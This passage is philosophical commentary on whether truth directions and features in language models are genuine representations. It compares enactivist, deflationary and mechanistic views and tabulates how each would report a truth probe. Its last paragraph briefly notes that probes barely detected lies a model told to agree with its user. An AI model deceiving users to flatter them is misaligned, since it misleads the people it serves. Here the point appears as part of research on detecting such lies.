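In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) deny that networks work with representations. Engineers often reuse the activations from one layer of a trained network for another task and call them representations. The paper argues that they are representations only for the engineer. It rejects stored symbols in favor of the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that past experience settles into habits as sediment settles in water. A network does not keep its training examples, but they shape the weights it uses on every new input.

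This account explains some failures well. An upside-down face looks monstrous to us, and a network that has only seen upright faces fails to recognise it. A system that worked with symbols for the parts of a face could rotate them. Haller and colleagues' results with unusual word order also fit this account, since the sentences state the same facts in an unfamiliar form.

However, Beckmann and colleagues mainly argue against the idea that networks contain symbols like those on a Turing machine's tape, each standing for one thing. Content does not require such symbols. If a theory like Millikan's is right, a habit spread over thousands of weights might still produce a state with truth conditions. The paper also relies on the difficulty of breaking a network's activity into meaningful parts, and research on features has since made this easier.

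Pierre Beckmann later wrote about that research much more favourably. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that features are the basis of a kind of conceptual understanding. The Golden Gate Bridge feature unites different ways of presenting the bridge, much as a person's concept of it does. They ask whether such a feature responds to the bridge (sensitivity), whether it responds most strongly only to the bridge (specificity), and whether strengthening it changes the output accordingly (causal efficacy).

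Ying and colleagues' general direction would do well on the first of these tests and badly on the last. The specialised directions would mostly pass the last test, but each would amount to a concept of one kind of truth. The tests are therefore more informative than a probe's score. All three, though, measure covariation and effects, so a feature could pass them without having accuracy conditions. That limitation matters more when Beckmann and Queloz attribute a further kind of understanding to language models, that of grasping facts such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, because a network can be said to grasp a fact only if it could also have got the fact wrong.

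### Content as a modelling tool

A deflationary view tries to keep talk of content while avoiding the hard problem. In *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, Gonçalves (2025) treats the content of states below the level of the whole person as a practical tool that scientists use in their models. If content belongs to the scientist's model, nobody has to explain how a physical state acquired it.

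This explains why the second description of the small network is useful even though the first is complete, since "false" is quicker to say and easier to remember than the algebra. It also lets researchers choose different contents for different purposes, though facts about the network limit their choice. "True", for example, is a bad description of a direction that reverses whenever a sentence contains "not". A deflationist can agree, and say that what a direction covaries with and what it affects limit which descriptions are useful.

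A drawback of this view is that if "true" and "widely stated in the training text" fit a direction's activations and effects equally well, no further fact determines which is its content. The direction's response to a popular myth would be an error under the first description but correct under the second. A researcher could not discover that the network had misrepresented the myth, and could only choose a description under which it had.

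### How to report a truth direction

People who hold these different views would report the same finding differently. Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's middle layers that separates true from false statements about cities.

| View | How the report might read |
| --- | --- |
| Hutto and Myin | The direction covaries with the truth of statements about cities and affects the output. |
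| Beckmann and colleagues | Training has left the network with a habit of responding differently to these statements, which we interpret as a response to truth. |
| Gonçalves | We model the direction as representing truth, which is useful for statements about cities. |
| Poldrack | The direction represents truth, since it reflects a structure in the world and plays a causal role in behaviour. |
| Beckmann and Queloz | The model has a truth feature that passed tests of sensitivity, specificity and causal efficacy. |

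*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* would set a stricter standard than any of these, because it reserves "representation" for patterns that meet criteria like Harding's, including the ability to misrepresent. Carl Sachs, a philosopher who commented on Hutto and Myin's posts, made the less restrictive proposal that neuroscientists keep their usual word and add an "e-" to it. The prefix comes from Huw Price, who distinguishes e-representations, which covary with the environment, from i-representations, which have a place in reasoning. Interpretability researchers could add the same prefix.

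The choice of words matters most when a probe fails. If the direction scores 0.57 on statements about five cities, Hutto and Myin would report a limit on the covariation. Someone who says the direction represents truth has to decide whether the network made mistakes about those statements, represented their truth somewhere else, or never represented truth as such. Readers can decide this themselves if a report gives the kinds of statement tested, the effects of intervening, and the standard for calling an exception an error.

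*The Concept of Representation in ML* defends the looser use of "representation" as practical for engineers, but warns that the temptation to read more into the word grows as models become more capable. For example, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell called their 2023 paper on truth probes *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. A probe that separates true statements from false ones does not establish that a model knows when it is lying, and the probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary statements barely detected the lies that a model told to agree with its user.
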